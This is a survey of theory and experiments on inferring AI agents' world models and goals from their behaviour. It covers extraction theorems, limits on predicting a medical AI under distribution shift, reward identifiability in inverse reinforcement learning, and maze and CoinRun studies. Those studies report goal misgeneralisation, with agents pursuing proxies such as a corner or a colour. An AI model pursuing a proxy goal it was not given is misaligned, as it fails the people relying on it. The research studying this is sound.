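*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for this success. It replaces the worst-case failure rate with an average over the test goals and proves a bound on the average error across all transitions. One part of the bound shrinks as 1/√n, but another is proportional to the average failure rate and doesn't shrink with deeper goals. The average error can also be low even if the estimate for one transition, which might be the important one, is bad.

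The experiment is limited evidence about networks like Gato because the test agents were model-based. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with them, although the extraction procedure used only its choices. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model an agent already has, but not that a cloned policy would acquire one. Deeper questions also cannot extract what an agent never learned. For agents with 500 steps of experience, the mean error was 0.171 at depth 10 and fell only to 0.155 at depth 600.

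### Agents that randomise or see only part of the world

The original theorem assumes a deterministic agent that sees the whole state of its environment. It doesn't cover Gato or NitroGen, because Gato draws its actions from a probability distribution, NitroGen generates its actions from random noise, and neither sees the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, though with some trade-offs.

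For agents that randomise, the proof requires a failure rate below one half. A robot that tosses a coin to decide which way to turn succeeds at least half as often as the best possible robot, whatever the door is like, so an observer learns nothing about the door from its turns. Below that failure rate, the observer looks for the point where the robot starts turning left more often than right. The error bound still shrinks as 1/√n, but it is looser. With P = 0.5, 25 pulls and a perfect agent, it is 0.18 instead of 0.10.

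Cifuentes proves the same bound for agents that see only part of the state. Surprisingly, the bound covers even a robot with no working sensors, because the goals refer to the true state of the world and have no time limit. A blind robot that moves at random will eventually reach the door and pull the handle, and its successes count whether or not it notices them. It needs knowledge only for its first turn. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to observations instead, a blind robot could be perfect while knowing nothing, and that a penalty for slowness might make the result false. The theorem therefore gives little evidence about whether a robot keeps track of a cup behind a closed door.

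Nayebi's result applies more directly to the cup. His agents bet on what they will observe if they carry out a given series of actions. He proves that an agent with low average regret, meaning that it loses little by its bets, must have different memory states after two histories that call for clearly different bets. Suppose a robot has watched somebody put the cup in the dishwasher. "Open the dishwasher and see a cup" is then a good bet, but it would be a bad one if the cup had gone into the cupboard. A robot with the same memory state in both cases must bet badly in at least one.

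Of the results here, this result comes closest to requiring a belief-like structure, because it concerns an internal state that tracks a fact the agent can't directly observe. It doesn't recover the true transition probabilities, since different hidden processes can produce the same observations. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) also studies memory rather than policies. Its agents aren't told which task or environment they are in, so they have to infer this from their own history.

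Cifuentes also requires a less general agent. The original theorem assumes competence at every goal up to depth n, and the number of such goals grows doubly exponentially with n, although Richens and colleagues note that their proof uses only a small subset. Cifuentes assumes competence only at goals with two alternatives, each a fixed series of outcomes. With the stiff door, a perfect robot would bet on seven openings in a row (21%) over a single failure (20%), but on a single failure over eight openings in a row (17%). Those two choices alone place P between about 0.797 and 0.812. For agents that don't randomise, the error in this version falls as log n / n, faster than 1/√n.

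### New goals and new environments

These results all concern task generalisation, in which an agent pursues new goals in an environment whose rules stay fixed. An earlier theorem, in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), covers domain generalisation, in which the agent pursues the same objective after the environment has changed.

The proof treats the environment as a set of variables that influence one another. An intervention changes the environment, for example by fixing one variable at a certain value. Suppose an agent makes near-optimal decisions after every such intervention and every random mixture of them. Its decisions then determine an approximate causal model of the environment, which specifies which variables influence which others and with what probabilities. An observer can recover this model by varying the mixture of interventions and noting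 where the agent's decision changes. The model becomes exact as the agent's decisions approach the optimum.

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a certain treatment. The doctor can't experiment on the patients to see what has changed. To keep making good decisions, the doctor must know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

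Richens and colleagues combine the two theorems and conclude that domain generalisation requires strictly more knowledge than task generalisation. Suppose a dishwasher has a light that is on whenever its door is locked. For any task in that kitchen, a robot needs to know only that the light and the lock go together. If somebody unscrews the bulb, the robot also needs to know that the lock controls the light, not the other way round, or it will try to open a locked door. It can't learn this from the transition probabilities, because they are the same for either direction of influence.

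An agent's success with many new instructions in familiar kitchens is therefore poor evidence of how well it will perform in an altered one. Success also can't be guaranteed if the training data fit both causal directions equally well, because no learning method can then tell them apart without further assumptions.

The causal theorem applies only if the agent can cope with interventions on every relevant variable and its decision does not affect the outcome by changing the environment. The second condition holds for a doctor classifying patients by risk, but not for a robot moving a cup. Richens and Everitt expect the proof to extend to cases like the robot's.

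### Why the good regulator theorem shows less

The idea that control requires a model is much older than these proofs. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must share the structure of the system it controls. The post *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* illustrates the paper's set-up with a thermostat that measures random changes in the outside temperature.

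Conant and Ashby proved only that there is a best regulator that always responds to the same state of the system in the same way. They counted this fixed rule as a model. But Richens and Everitt point out that the rule can be trivial, because it may prescribe the same response to every state. For example, if low heating were best in all weather, a heater stuck on low would count as a model of the weather.

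*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) argues that the theorem's claim is false if making a model means reconstructing a system's variables or structure from information about them. *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (Thobani, 2024) likewise objects that the principle's definition of an internal model covers systems that don't use one. The newer theorems avoid this problem because they yield numerical predictions that an observer can check, for example by comparing a recovered probability of 0.8 with how often the door opens.

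### From the theorem to a real agent

Even so, a policy can contain information that the agent never uses as a model. The robot's software could be just an enormous list with "left" or "right" written beside every possible goal. An observer could recover P = 0.8 for the door from that list, even though the software would never store that number, simulate a pull or compare two possible futures. Richens and colleagues accept that their theorem doesn't show what an agent uses its world model for. Evidence of planning has to come from elsewhere, such as interventions on a network's activations.

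The theorem doesn't show where the information is stored either. Richens and colleagues reason that the activations must encode it, because the policy is a function of them. But the extraction procedure combines the agent's choices on many separate errands. During any one errand, the activations may hold little more than the choice it requires. A linear probe for the probability that the door opens could therefore fail on an agent that satisfies every condition of the theorem.

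It is also hard to show that a real agent meets the competence condition. The failure rate compares the agent with the best possible policy, so testers would need to know how well that policy does. In a kitchen, they would have to measure the probabilities first. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an imperfect agent never randomises and acts only on its goal and the current state, it will exceed any failure rate below 1 at some goal depth. The original theorem still holds at whatever depth the agent can manage, but setting deeper goals can't keep improving the estimates obtained from such an agent.

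Lu and colleagues propose certifying one transition at a time, by offering the agent bets about that transition and checking whether its answers agree with the transition's known probability. They tried this in a maze with 625 states. The agent took near-optimal routes to a key and a door at certified transitions, but often got stuck in loops when the targets were a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification.

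This helps with prediction because it shows where in an environment an observer can rely on the agent. But the tester must already have a good estimate of the probability in question. Here too, the agent planned with a learned model. Lu and colleagues also prove that, without an outside check, an observer can construct a false model of the world under which an incompetent agent looks competent. This is one of several limits on inferring beliefs from behaviour.

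The theorem implies that if a domain is too complex or changes too quickly for anyone to learn how it responds to actions, no agent can guarantee success at long tasks there. Richens and colleagues expect that agents in such domains will have to keep learning as they work, at whatever speed the environment allows.

The theorem can't predict which goal an agent will pursue, because it takes the goal as given. The robot that delivers a blue jug when its owner asks for a white cup fails the goal it was given, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, although it may know as much about cupboards and handles as a robot that brings the cup. An observer who assumed that both robots were pursuing the same goal could wrongly conclude that the one that brought the jug was ignorant about the kitchen.

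## Proofs about how far past behaviour fixes future behaviour

Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer may be unable to predict what an agent will do outside its training environment, even if the observer knows the agent's goals exactly and knows that the agent understands its training environment perfectly. They also calculate how much the observer can still predict. The observer sees everything that happens in one environment, including the information the agent receives, its decisions and how well each decision turns out. Then something in the environment changes, and the observer tries to work out which decisions the agent will not take.

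### Causal models and interventions

Bellot and colleagues describe both the environment and the agent's picture of it as structural causal models. Such a model consists of variables, hidden factors with fixed probabilities, and a rule for each variable that computes it from other variables and hidden factors. For example, air pressure might determine both a barometer's reading and the chance of rain.

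An intervention, written do(z), replaces the rule for the variable Z with the fixed value z and leaves all the other rules unchanged. For example, a low barometer reading normally predicts rain well, but holding the needle at "low" does not make rain more likely. One rule can be replaced on its own because each rule represents what *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls a local mechanism, which can change while the others stay the same.

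The agent's model is a mathematical description that reproduces its choices, and nothing in the network has to resemble it. A belief is any probability that follows from the model, such as an 80% chance that a treatment will work. An agent is grounded in an environment if its beliefs about the effects of its decisions there are correct:

P̂_d(V) = P_d(V) for every decision d.

V stands for all the observed variables, P_d for their actual probabilities when the agent takes decision d, and P̂_d for their probabilities in the agent's model. Bellot and colleagues assume grounding, which they think may be reasonable for an agent that learned by reinforcement in that environment. They also assume that the agent takes the decision with the highest expected utility in its model, and that the observer can see the utility, Y, which lies between 0 and 1.

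The agent is weakly predictable after a change if the observer can rule out at least one decision because that decision would be inferior under every model the agent might have. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all decisions but one. Weak predictability may be enough for safety if the decision ruled out is the dangerous one.

### Two models of the same patients

In the main example, a medical AI chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. Y is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. Z is the patient's blood pressure, simplified to two levels, 0 and 1. Hidden differences, such as fitness, divide the patients into five equally common types. The hospital then considers using the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes blood pressure at 1. The last two columns of the table give two models the AI might have of what would happen to these patients.

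| Patient type | Blood pressure in training | Treatments that work in training | With the drug, model A | With the drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 only | 1 only | 1 only |
| 2 | 0 | 1 only | Neither | 0 only |
| 3 | 0 | 0 only | 1 only | 0 only |
| 4 | 1 | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | 0 | Neither | 1 only | 0 only |

In training, treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and treatment 0 cures 40%, so the AI prefers treatment 1. Treatment 1 has an even larger advantage among patients whose blood pressure is 1, curing all of them while treatment 0 cures half. Anyone extrapolating from this record would expect the AI to choose treatment 1 for patients on the drug.

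But the drug changes nothing for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already 1. It gives the other three types a blood pressure they never had in training, so the training data doesn't show how they would then respond to either treatment. Under model A, treatment 1 would cure 80% of patients on the drug and treatment 0 would cure 20%. Under model B, treatment 1 would cure 40% and treatment 0 would cure 80%, so the AI would switch to treatment 0. Both models match the training data exactly, and more data from the same environment would never show which one is correct.

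The preference gap is the expected utility of treatment 1 minus that of treatment 0, according to the agent's model of the changed environment. It is +0.6 under model A and −0.4 under model B. Model B is the least favourable to treatment 1 that fits the training data, because all three unseen types recover only with treatment 0. At the opposite extreme, all three recover only with treatment 1. Treatment 1 would then cure everybody and treatment 0 would cure 20%, so the gap would be +0.8. The training data therefore narrow the gap's possible range from between −1 and +1 to between −0.4 and +0.8, so the agent could still prefer either treatment.

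This calculation assumes that the AI knows about the second drug and considers its effects. An AI that saw only a blood pressure of 1 would be easier to predict, because it would treat these patients like any others with that reading and choose treatment 1.

### When an observer can rule out a decision

The first theorem generalises this reasoning about extremes. Suppose the change fixes Z at z. The observer can rule out decision d\* if some other decision d would still be better when every unseen case went as badly as possible for d and as well as possible for d\*. When Y is either 0 or 1 and the agent has no further information about the case, the condition is

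P_d(z, Y = 1) + P_d\*(z, Y = 0) > 1.

The first term is the probability that z holds and d succeeds when the agent takes d in training. The second is the probability that z holds and d\* fails when the agent takes d\*. The observer needs results for both decisions, so the agent must have tried both. When the medical AI gives treatment 1, z holds and the treatment succeeds in 40% of cases. When it gives treatment 0, z holds and the treatment fails in 20%. The sum is 0.6, which is too low to rule out treatment 0. With the treatments swapped, the sum is only 0.2.

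The converse also holds. If no pair of decisions satisfies the condition, Bellot and colleagues can always construct models that fit all the data but differ on which decision is better, so a cleverer analysis of the same data could not settle the question.

Neither term can be larger than the probability of z. If the agent's decision doesn't affect Z, an observer therefore can't rule anything out when z held in half of the training cases or fewer, however large the difference between the decisions. When z held in more than half, the observer can rule something out only if d succeeded more often than d\* among the cases with z, by a margin of more than (1 − P(z))/P(z).

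| Share of training cases in which z held | Lead that d needs over d\* in those cases |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | No lead is enough |
| 60% | 67 percentage points |
| 70% | 43 points |
| 80% | 25 points |
| 90% | 11 points |
| 99% | 1 point |

Treatment 1 led by 50 points among patients with a blood pressure of 1. It would have led overall if those patients had made up more than two-thirds of the total, but they made up only 40%.

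Predictions about a particular kind of case are harder still. Suppose blood pressure was 1 for 90% of patients in training, a tenth of those patients had headaches, and the observer wants to predict what the AI will do for a patient on the drug who has a headache. The drug might cause headaches in people who wouldn't otherwise have them, and the AI could believe anything about how those people respond. In the general version of the theorem, the required lead is (1 − P(z)) divided by the share of all patients with both z and a headache. Here that is 0.10/0.09, or 111 points, which is impossible.

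This is a problem for predicting generalist agents, because people most want predictions about conditions that were rare in training. Lu and colleagues have a similar difficulty recovering an agent's world model, which they attribute mainly to rare transitions and to bottlenecks, the states an agent must pass through to reach others.

### More environments, and changes of unknown kind

Observing the agent in several environments helps if some of them already contain part of the coming change. Suppose a hospital plans to fix every patient's blood pressure at 1 and put everyone on a low-salt diet. At the hospital where the AI trained, 40% of patients already meet both conditions. At a second hospital, everyone is on the diet and 80% have a blood pressure of 1. The range of possible preference gaps is twice as wide as the share of patients who do not already meet both conditions. If the AI is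 grounded in both hospitals, data from the second narrow the range from 1.2 to at most 0.4.

The observer can also take the lower limit for one treatment from the first hospital and the upper limit for the other treatment from the second hospital. Bellot and colleagues prove that data from such an environment never widen the range. But the proof doesn't cover environments that differ in ways unrelated to the change, so it doesn't support the idea that variety is useful in itself.

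If the AI knows only that something will change how patients' blood pressure is determined, the observer cannot rule out any behaviour, whatever the training data. Suppose the AI expects the change to reverse every patient's blood pressure, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Every patient would then have a blood pressure at which nobody had seen that type of patient treated. The AI could therefore believe that treatment 0 now cures everybody and treatment 1 cures nobody, or the reverse.

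Partial information about the new environment helps a little. In one example, the AI moves to an older population in which 90% of patients have a blood pressure of 1, compared with 40% in training, and nobody knows the reason for the difference. For patients with that blood pressure, the preference gap lies between −0.55 and +1. This bound isn't the tightest possible, so the method may miss some decisions that an observer could rule out.

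### Weaker assumptions about the agent

Real agents have imperfect beliefs and don't always maximise what their developers measure, so Bellot and colleagues recalculate the range for the medical AI under weaker assumptions.

| Assumption about the medical AI | Range of the preference gap |
|---|---|
| Correct beliefs about training and a known goal | −0.4 to +0.8 |
| No belief about training wrong by more than 0.1 | −0.55 to +0.88 |
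| A proxy goal that is met in at least 90% of the cases where the patient recovers | −0.64 to +0.82 |
| A goal with no known relation to recovery | −1 to +1 |

The proxy goal might be the AI's own notion of a patient's progress, which usually but not always matches the measured outcome. The observer doesn't need to know whether the two will still match after the change, because the range already allows for a mismatch. But the observer does have to assume something about how they match in training. The last row shows that an observer who knows nothing about the agent's goal can't predict anything from its behaviour.

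An agent may also fail to notice small differences in expected utility. If it reliably prefers the better decision only when the difference is greater than some amount λ, the sum in the first theorem must exceed 1 + λ.

Knowing the causal structure narrows the range. Suppose that, among patients of the same age group, no hidden factor influences both blood pressure and recovery. We can then use the recovery of patients whose blood pressure is naturally 1 to predict the recovery of patients in the same age group whose blood pressure is 1 because of the drug. The AI must also know that there is no such hidden factor, since the prediction is about its beliefs.

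Other assumptions are harder to relax. The theorems assume unlimited data, so estimates from a small sample could mislead. They also exclude feedback, where a variable influences itself through others, and Bellot and colleagues warn that the bounds may be unreliable where feedback matters. The framework fits a choice between two treatments better than it fits a robot arm that pushes a cup, looks at the result and pushes again.

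### Beliefs about fairness and harm

An agent's causal model also contains beliefs about what would have happened if things had been different, and some definitions of fairness depend on those beliefs. Under one definition, a decision is fair to a patient if the patient's expected outcome would have been the same had they belonged to another group. Bellot and colleagues ask whether an observer can tell if an agent believes its decisions are fair in this sense.

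An observer can't tell from an agent's behaviour whether the agent believes it is treating two groups unfairly. Suppose a treatment cures 70% of the patients in one group. The agent might believe that the treatment would have cured all of these patients, or none of them, if they had belonged to the other group. It could therefore believe that switching groups would change their cure rate by anything from −0.7 to +0.3. Whatever the actual cure rate, this range includes zero, so the observer can never conclude that the agent believes it is being unfair. The range also has a width of 1, so the observer can never conclude that the agent believes it is close to fair. An auditor can still measure whether the groups actually fare differently.

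They also consider direct discrimination, which is the effect of group membership when everything else stays the same. An agent's behaviour constrains its beliefs about this effect only slightly. Their formulas imply that the range of values the agent could believe is never narrower than 1 and always includes zero.

Beliefs about harm are easier to infer. Here a decision harms someone if a default decision would have left them better off. In training, treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and treatment 0 cures 40%. The patients harmed by treatment 1 are those whom only treatment 0 would have cured. They make up at most 40% of all patients, and possibly none. If treatment 1 cured 90%, at most 10% could be harmed. Behaviour therefore sets upper and lower limits on how much harm a grounded agent believes its decisions cause.

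### Many rewards fit one policy

The medical example assumes that the observer knows the agent's goal and is uncertain about its beliefs. In inverse reinforcement learning, the observer instead knows how the environment responds to actions and tries to infer the goal from behaviour. The goal is a reward function, which gives each state a number for how much the agent gains there. An observer who knew this function could predict the agent's behaviour in a new environment by calculating which actions would earn the most reward.

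Many reward functions fit any given policy, but some of this ambiguity is harmless. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) points out that rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same choices everywhere as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because only the units and the starting point differ. A reward that is the same in every state fits any behaviour, so no experiment can exclude it, but an observer can reasonably assume that the agent isn't completely indifferent.

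The ambiguity matters when two goals lead to the same actions in the environments the observer has seen. For example, the behaviour of the household robot trained only with blue cups fits a reward for cups and a reward for blue things equally well. Watching a robot in a flat with only unbreakable cups also can't show how much trouble it would take to avoid breaking a breakable one.

Ng and Russell found an exact test in 2000 for whether a reward function fits a policy π. Let R be the list of rewards for all states, P_π the table of transition probabilities when the agent follows π, and P_a the table when it takes action a. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Then R fits π if, for every action a,

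(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0,

where I is the identity matrix. The part (I − γP_π)⁻¹ R gives the total reward the agent can expect from each state if it follows π. The inequality means that the agent can never gain by taking action a once and then returning to π.

Each new environment adds inequalities that the same R must satisfy, so the set of possible rewards shrinks or stays the same. In a flat with a white cup and a blue jug, the agent's choice would distinguish a reward for cups from a reward for blue things. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can design environments freely needs only a few to remove all but the harmless kinds of ambiguity. An observer restricted to a fixed list can do nearly as well as possible by always choosing the environment that adds the most information.

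What an observer can infer about an agent's reward depends on the environment in which they watch it. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two layouts in which every reward that fits optimal behaviour in the first also fits it in the second, but not the other way round. Someone who watches the agent only in the second layout may therefore infer a reward that does not fit its behaviour in the first.

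*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) cites recent work showing that two environments can be enough to infer a transferable reward if they respond to actions in sufficiently different ways. The paper's method cycles through the available environments until it has a rough estimate of the reward, then keeps requesting demonstrations in whichever environment should reduce the remaining uncertainty most. It learned equally transferable rewards from as little as a fifth of the demonstrations that other methods needed.

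Villin and colleagues prove that the error in the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds of demonstrations. In an environment outside that set, some error may remain however many demonstrations the observer collects. They also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features the observer has listed in advance, so an observer who left colour off the list could never discover that a robot wants blue things.

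Prediction doesn't always require identifying a single reward function, because all the ones that fit past behaviour may lead to the same actions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this point about computing an optimal policy. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that a reward learned in several environments will transfer, even if it isn't fully identified, when the environments' tables of transition probabilities are linearly independent. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes all the rewards that the data allow instead of adding assumptions until only one is left. This is similar to reporting a range for the medical AI's preferences.

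The same ambiguity affects attempts to reconstruct the rewards that language models learned from human feedback. *Learning from Failures* (2025) criticises earlier methods for weighting all comparisons between two answers equally. It reduces the ambiguity by using failures as extra constraints on the reward.

These results assume that the agent understands its environment, and the medical example assumes a known goal. With a trained agent, we may be unsure of both its understanding and its goal. If a robot drives past a white cup because it doesn't recognise it as a cup, inverse reinforcement learning will yield the wrong goal.

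### Evidence beyond the behavioural record

The ranges for the medical AI cover every causal model that fits the data, however far-fetched. Bellot and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of probabilities may be a limitation, and contrast their approach with work by Bengio and colleagues (2024), who give each candidate model a probability based on the data. But models A and B fit the training data equally well, so those data can't change how probable one is relative to the other. An observer who wants to favour one of them needs other evidence.

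The training process might supply it. If the AI had studied pharmacology textbooks that explain how the second drug interacts with each treatment, the observer could use them to guess what the AI believes. Researchers could also look inside the network for a state that represents how patients on the drug will respond, and alter that state to see whether the AI's choice changes. Or they could observe similar agents. If twenty AIs with the same training had all stayed with treatment 1 when their patients began taking the drug, they could reasonably expect the next one to do the same, although the theorem wouldn't rule out treatment 0.

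The observer could ask a language model which treatment it would choose. Bellot and colleagues leave these answers out of their analysis because a model's answers may not match its behaviour.

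## Training experiments: which goals agents learn and carry into new situations

An experimenter can offer the robot that fetched blue cups a choice between a white cup and a blue jug, rather than rely on its past behaviour. Experimenters can also train hundreds of agents in slightly different ways and compare their choices. Training that many agents is practical only with small networks, so most of the evidence comes from mazes and simple video games. These experiments show which goals agents learn when several would have earned the same reward, and how well researchers can predict the outcome from the training alone.

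### Cheese, coins and keys

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) produced the first experimental examples of goal misgeneralisation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent to move a mouse through mazes with a new layout each time but always with cheese in the top right corner. When they put the cheese somewhere else, the mouse ignored it and found its way to the corner. They saw the same thing in CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they put the coin in a random place, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

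In a third game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. In tests with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys at the top of the screen, which only showed how many it was holding.

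To distinguish a wrong goal from a loss of competence, Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of an agent's path x:

p_agent(x) = Σ_R p(x | R) p(R)
p_device(x) = Σ_d p(x | d) p(d)

The probability of a system's path can be calculated under two explanations. The first assumes that the system was pursuing a goal and averages over possible goals. The second assumes that it was following a fixed rule that links situations to moves without any goal, and averages over possible rules. In a small grid world, a path that led efficiently to the goal's old location was millions of times more probable under the first explanation. For a path that began in an unfamiliar place and got stuck, the probability that the system was pursuing a goal was only 7%. The calculation quickly becomes too large for complex environments, and someone has to choose the list of possible goals.

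Even a small agent may not have a single goal. The CoinRun agent had two parts, an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated its future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was touching the wall at the end of the level, where the coin used to be. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent walked through it and kept going right in all 114 cases. Anyone who had inferred the agent's goal from the critic's estimates would have expected it to stop at the wall.

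More varied training helps. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In the cheese maze, however, the agent kept relying on location until the cheese could appear across a fairly large part of the maze.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) attributes part of the problem to the standard practice of training agents to maximise average reward. If the cheese is away from the corner in one maze in a thousand, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.1% of the available reward, and imperfect training may never correct this. The alternative, minimax regret, is to minimise the largest expected regret, where regret is the gap between the agent's reward and the best possible reward. A mouse that fails completely in the unusual maze has a large regret there, however rare that maze is. The paper proves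 that goal misgeneralisation can persist when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately achieves minimax regret. In grid-world tests, existing regret-based methods were more robust than standard training, although they didn't always find the minimax regret policy.

### The same training with a different random seed

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. This suggests that such agents generalise by colour and not by shape.

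Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined that conclusion by training over 1,000 agents. They noticed that the original software shrank each image before the agent received it, which made lines vanish about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. So they redrew the objects in pure colours and cut the maze to 5 by 5 squares. These changes also reduced a training run from about 40 hours of processor time to 40 minutes.

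Researchers trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, varying only the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the sequence of training mazes. When they gave these agents a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most chose the gem, though several had no preference. When they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem. The agents had the same training procedure and were equally skilled in mazes, but had acquired different preferences by chance.

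The explanation seems to be that screens make yellow by mixing red and green, and the network receives the red, green and blue parts of the image separately. It can therefore find a yellow line by looking for either red or green, and both work equally well in training. A red line contains no green, so an agent that looks for green goes to the yellow gem instead. If the line is green, the same agent may well choose it over the gem, while an agent that looks for red will choose the gem. An apparent preference for shape can therefore come from detecting a single colour.

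In a test on plain black backgrounds, agents that chose a green line over a red line also tended to choose a yellow gem over a red line, as this account predicts. But the relationship explained only 56% of the variation, so the choice of colour channel isn't the only factor.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three colour channels. Only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. An experimenter who trained only 50 of them would have had about a one in ten chance of including it. Forecasts based on a modest sample of similar agents can therefore easily miss a rare preference.

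### 298 agents and 276 choices

Developers usually train modern AI systems in several stages, each with its own objective. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studies how successive stages combine to determine what an agent pursues.

Their mazes are 8-by-8 grids in which about a fifth of the squares are walls. The agent sees the maze as an image and moves one square at a time. It earns 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 0.1 for every other move, and the episode ends after 200 moves if it hasn't got there. The goal is a black, red or blue object shaped like a cross, diamond, plus or ring. The agent's network has 4.8 million weights, about 1/250 as many as Gato.

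Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 possible goals. They then trained copies of each agent on each of the eight red or black goals, which produced 96 agents with two stages of training. Another 190 agents trained with distractors, which were objects that earned nothing. Each of the 298 agents had its own sequence of goals and distractors, which Brown and Young call a training pipeline.

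Brown and Young tested every agent in mazes containing two objects. The 24 kinds of object, which included one colour and two shapes that had never been goals, made 276 pairs. The agents played 100 episodes with each pair, and Brown and Young recorded how often each agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither. An agent's preference here means this record.

### Scores that predict choices

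Nothing in training required these preferences to be consistent. An agent could have chosen crosses over rings, rings over diamonds and diamonds over crosses. Brown and Young tested for consistency with the Boltzmann-rational model, which gives each object a score and assumes that the agent usually, but not always, goes to the object with the higher one:

P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score_A − score_B)).

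If the scores are equal, the agent chooses each object half the time. If A's score is higher by 1, the agent chooses A 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, 88% of the time. The model therefore also predicts choices between pairs that nobody has tried. Suppose an agent chooses a red cross over a red ring 73% of the time, and the red ring over a black ring equally often. Each gap is 1, so the red cross must score 2 higher than the black ring, and the agent should choose the cross over the black ring 88% of the time. Chess ratings work the same way, with a gap of 1 equal to about 174 rating points.

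Brown and Young fitted the scores to three-quarters of each agent's pairs and used them to predict its choices in the rest. The scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties. For most purposes, 24 scores can therefore replace separate measurements of all 276 pairs.

The scores pass Dennett's test for attributing desires, because they predict choices that the observer hasn't seen. They don't show that the network contains a ranking of objects, since an agent that headed for whatever most strongly activated a "red" detector and a "cross" detector would also have consistent scores. A single set of scores may be too simple for other systems. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) found that a mixture of several rankings often explained language models' choices better.

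### What early training leaves behind

In these mazes, a goal's shape generally affected agents' later choices more than its colour, the reverse of what the yellow gem seemed to show. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. But the balance between shape and colour depended on the goal. An agent trained to reach a red cross mainly pursued crosses of any colour, while an agent trained to reach a red diamond mainly pursued red things. It is therefore not safe to assume that a new agent will follow colour, or that it will follow shape, even if it has the same type of network.

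Preferences from the first stage also persisted through the second. For example, Brown and Young trained an agent on a blue diamond and then on a red cross. It came to value crosses, but it kept a strong preference for blue things and for diamonds, although neither was rewarded in the second stage. An observer who knew only the most recent training objective would have missed these earlier preferences.

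When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature became stronger and it learned much less about the new feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross strongly preferred red, but had a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross. The agent trained on both goals already headed for red things when the second stage began, so it could succeed with little further learning. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". A rat that has learned to expect food after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

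Blocking makes the order of training matter. Agents trained on the red cross and then the red diamond often had a much stronger preference for crosses than agents trained in the reverse order. Order had no strong effect when the goals had nothing in common. By analogy, a household robot that learned to fetch blue cups and then blue bowls might never learn much about bowls, and its developers wouldn't find out until they asked for a white bowl.

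### Predicting preferences from the training pipeline

Brown and Young call their method of predicting these preferences latent policy gradients. Instead of training the real network, it simulates how a few numbers would change during training. These numbers determine a value for each colour and shape, and the value v of an object is the sum of the values of its two features. If the maze contains objects A and B, the simulated agent reaches A first with probability

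P(A) = e^(v_A) / (e^(v_A) + e^(v_B) + 1),

where the 1 stands for reaching neither. This is the Boltzmann-rational model with "neither" as a third option that always has a score of zero.

In a stage with one goal and no distractor, the probability of reaching the goal is p = e^v / (1 + e^v). The method repeatedly adjusts the numbers in whichever direction most increases

J = p + τ h(p), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

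The first term rewards reaching the goal. The second is largest when p is one half, so it keeps the simulated agent imperfect, like the real agents. The adjustment has no further effect once v reaches 1/τ. The values at the end of each stage are the starting values for the next, and the final values give a prediction for every pair of objects.

A simplified case shows how this reproduces the experimental results. In this case, all features are learned equally fast, all values start at zero and τ is 0.5, so training continues until the goal's value reaches 2.

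| Training so far | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red diamond | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |

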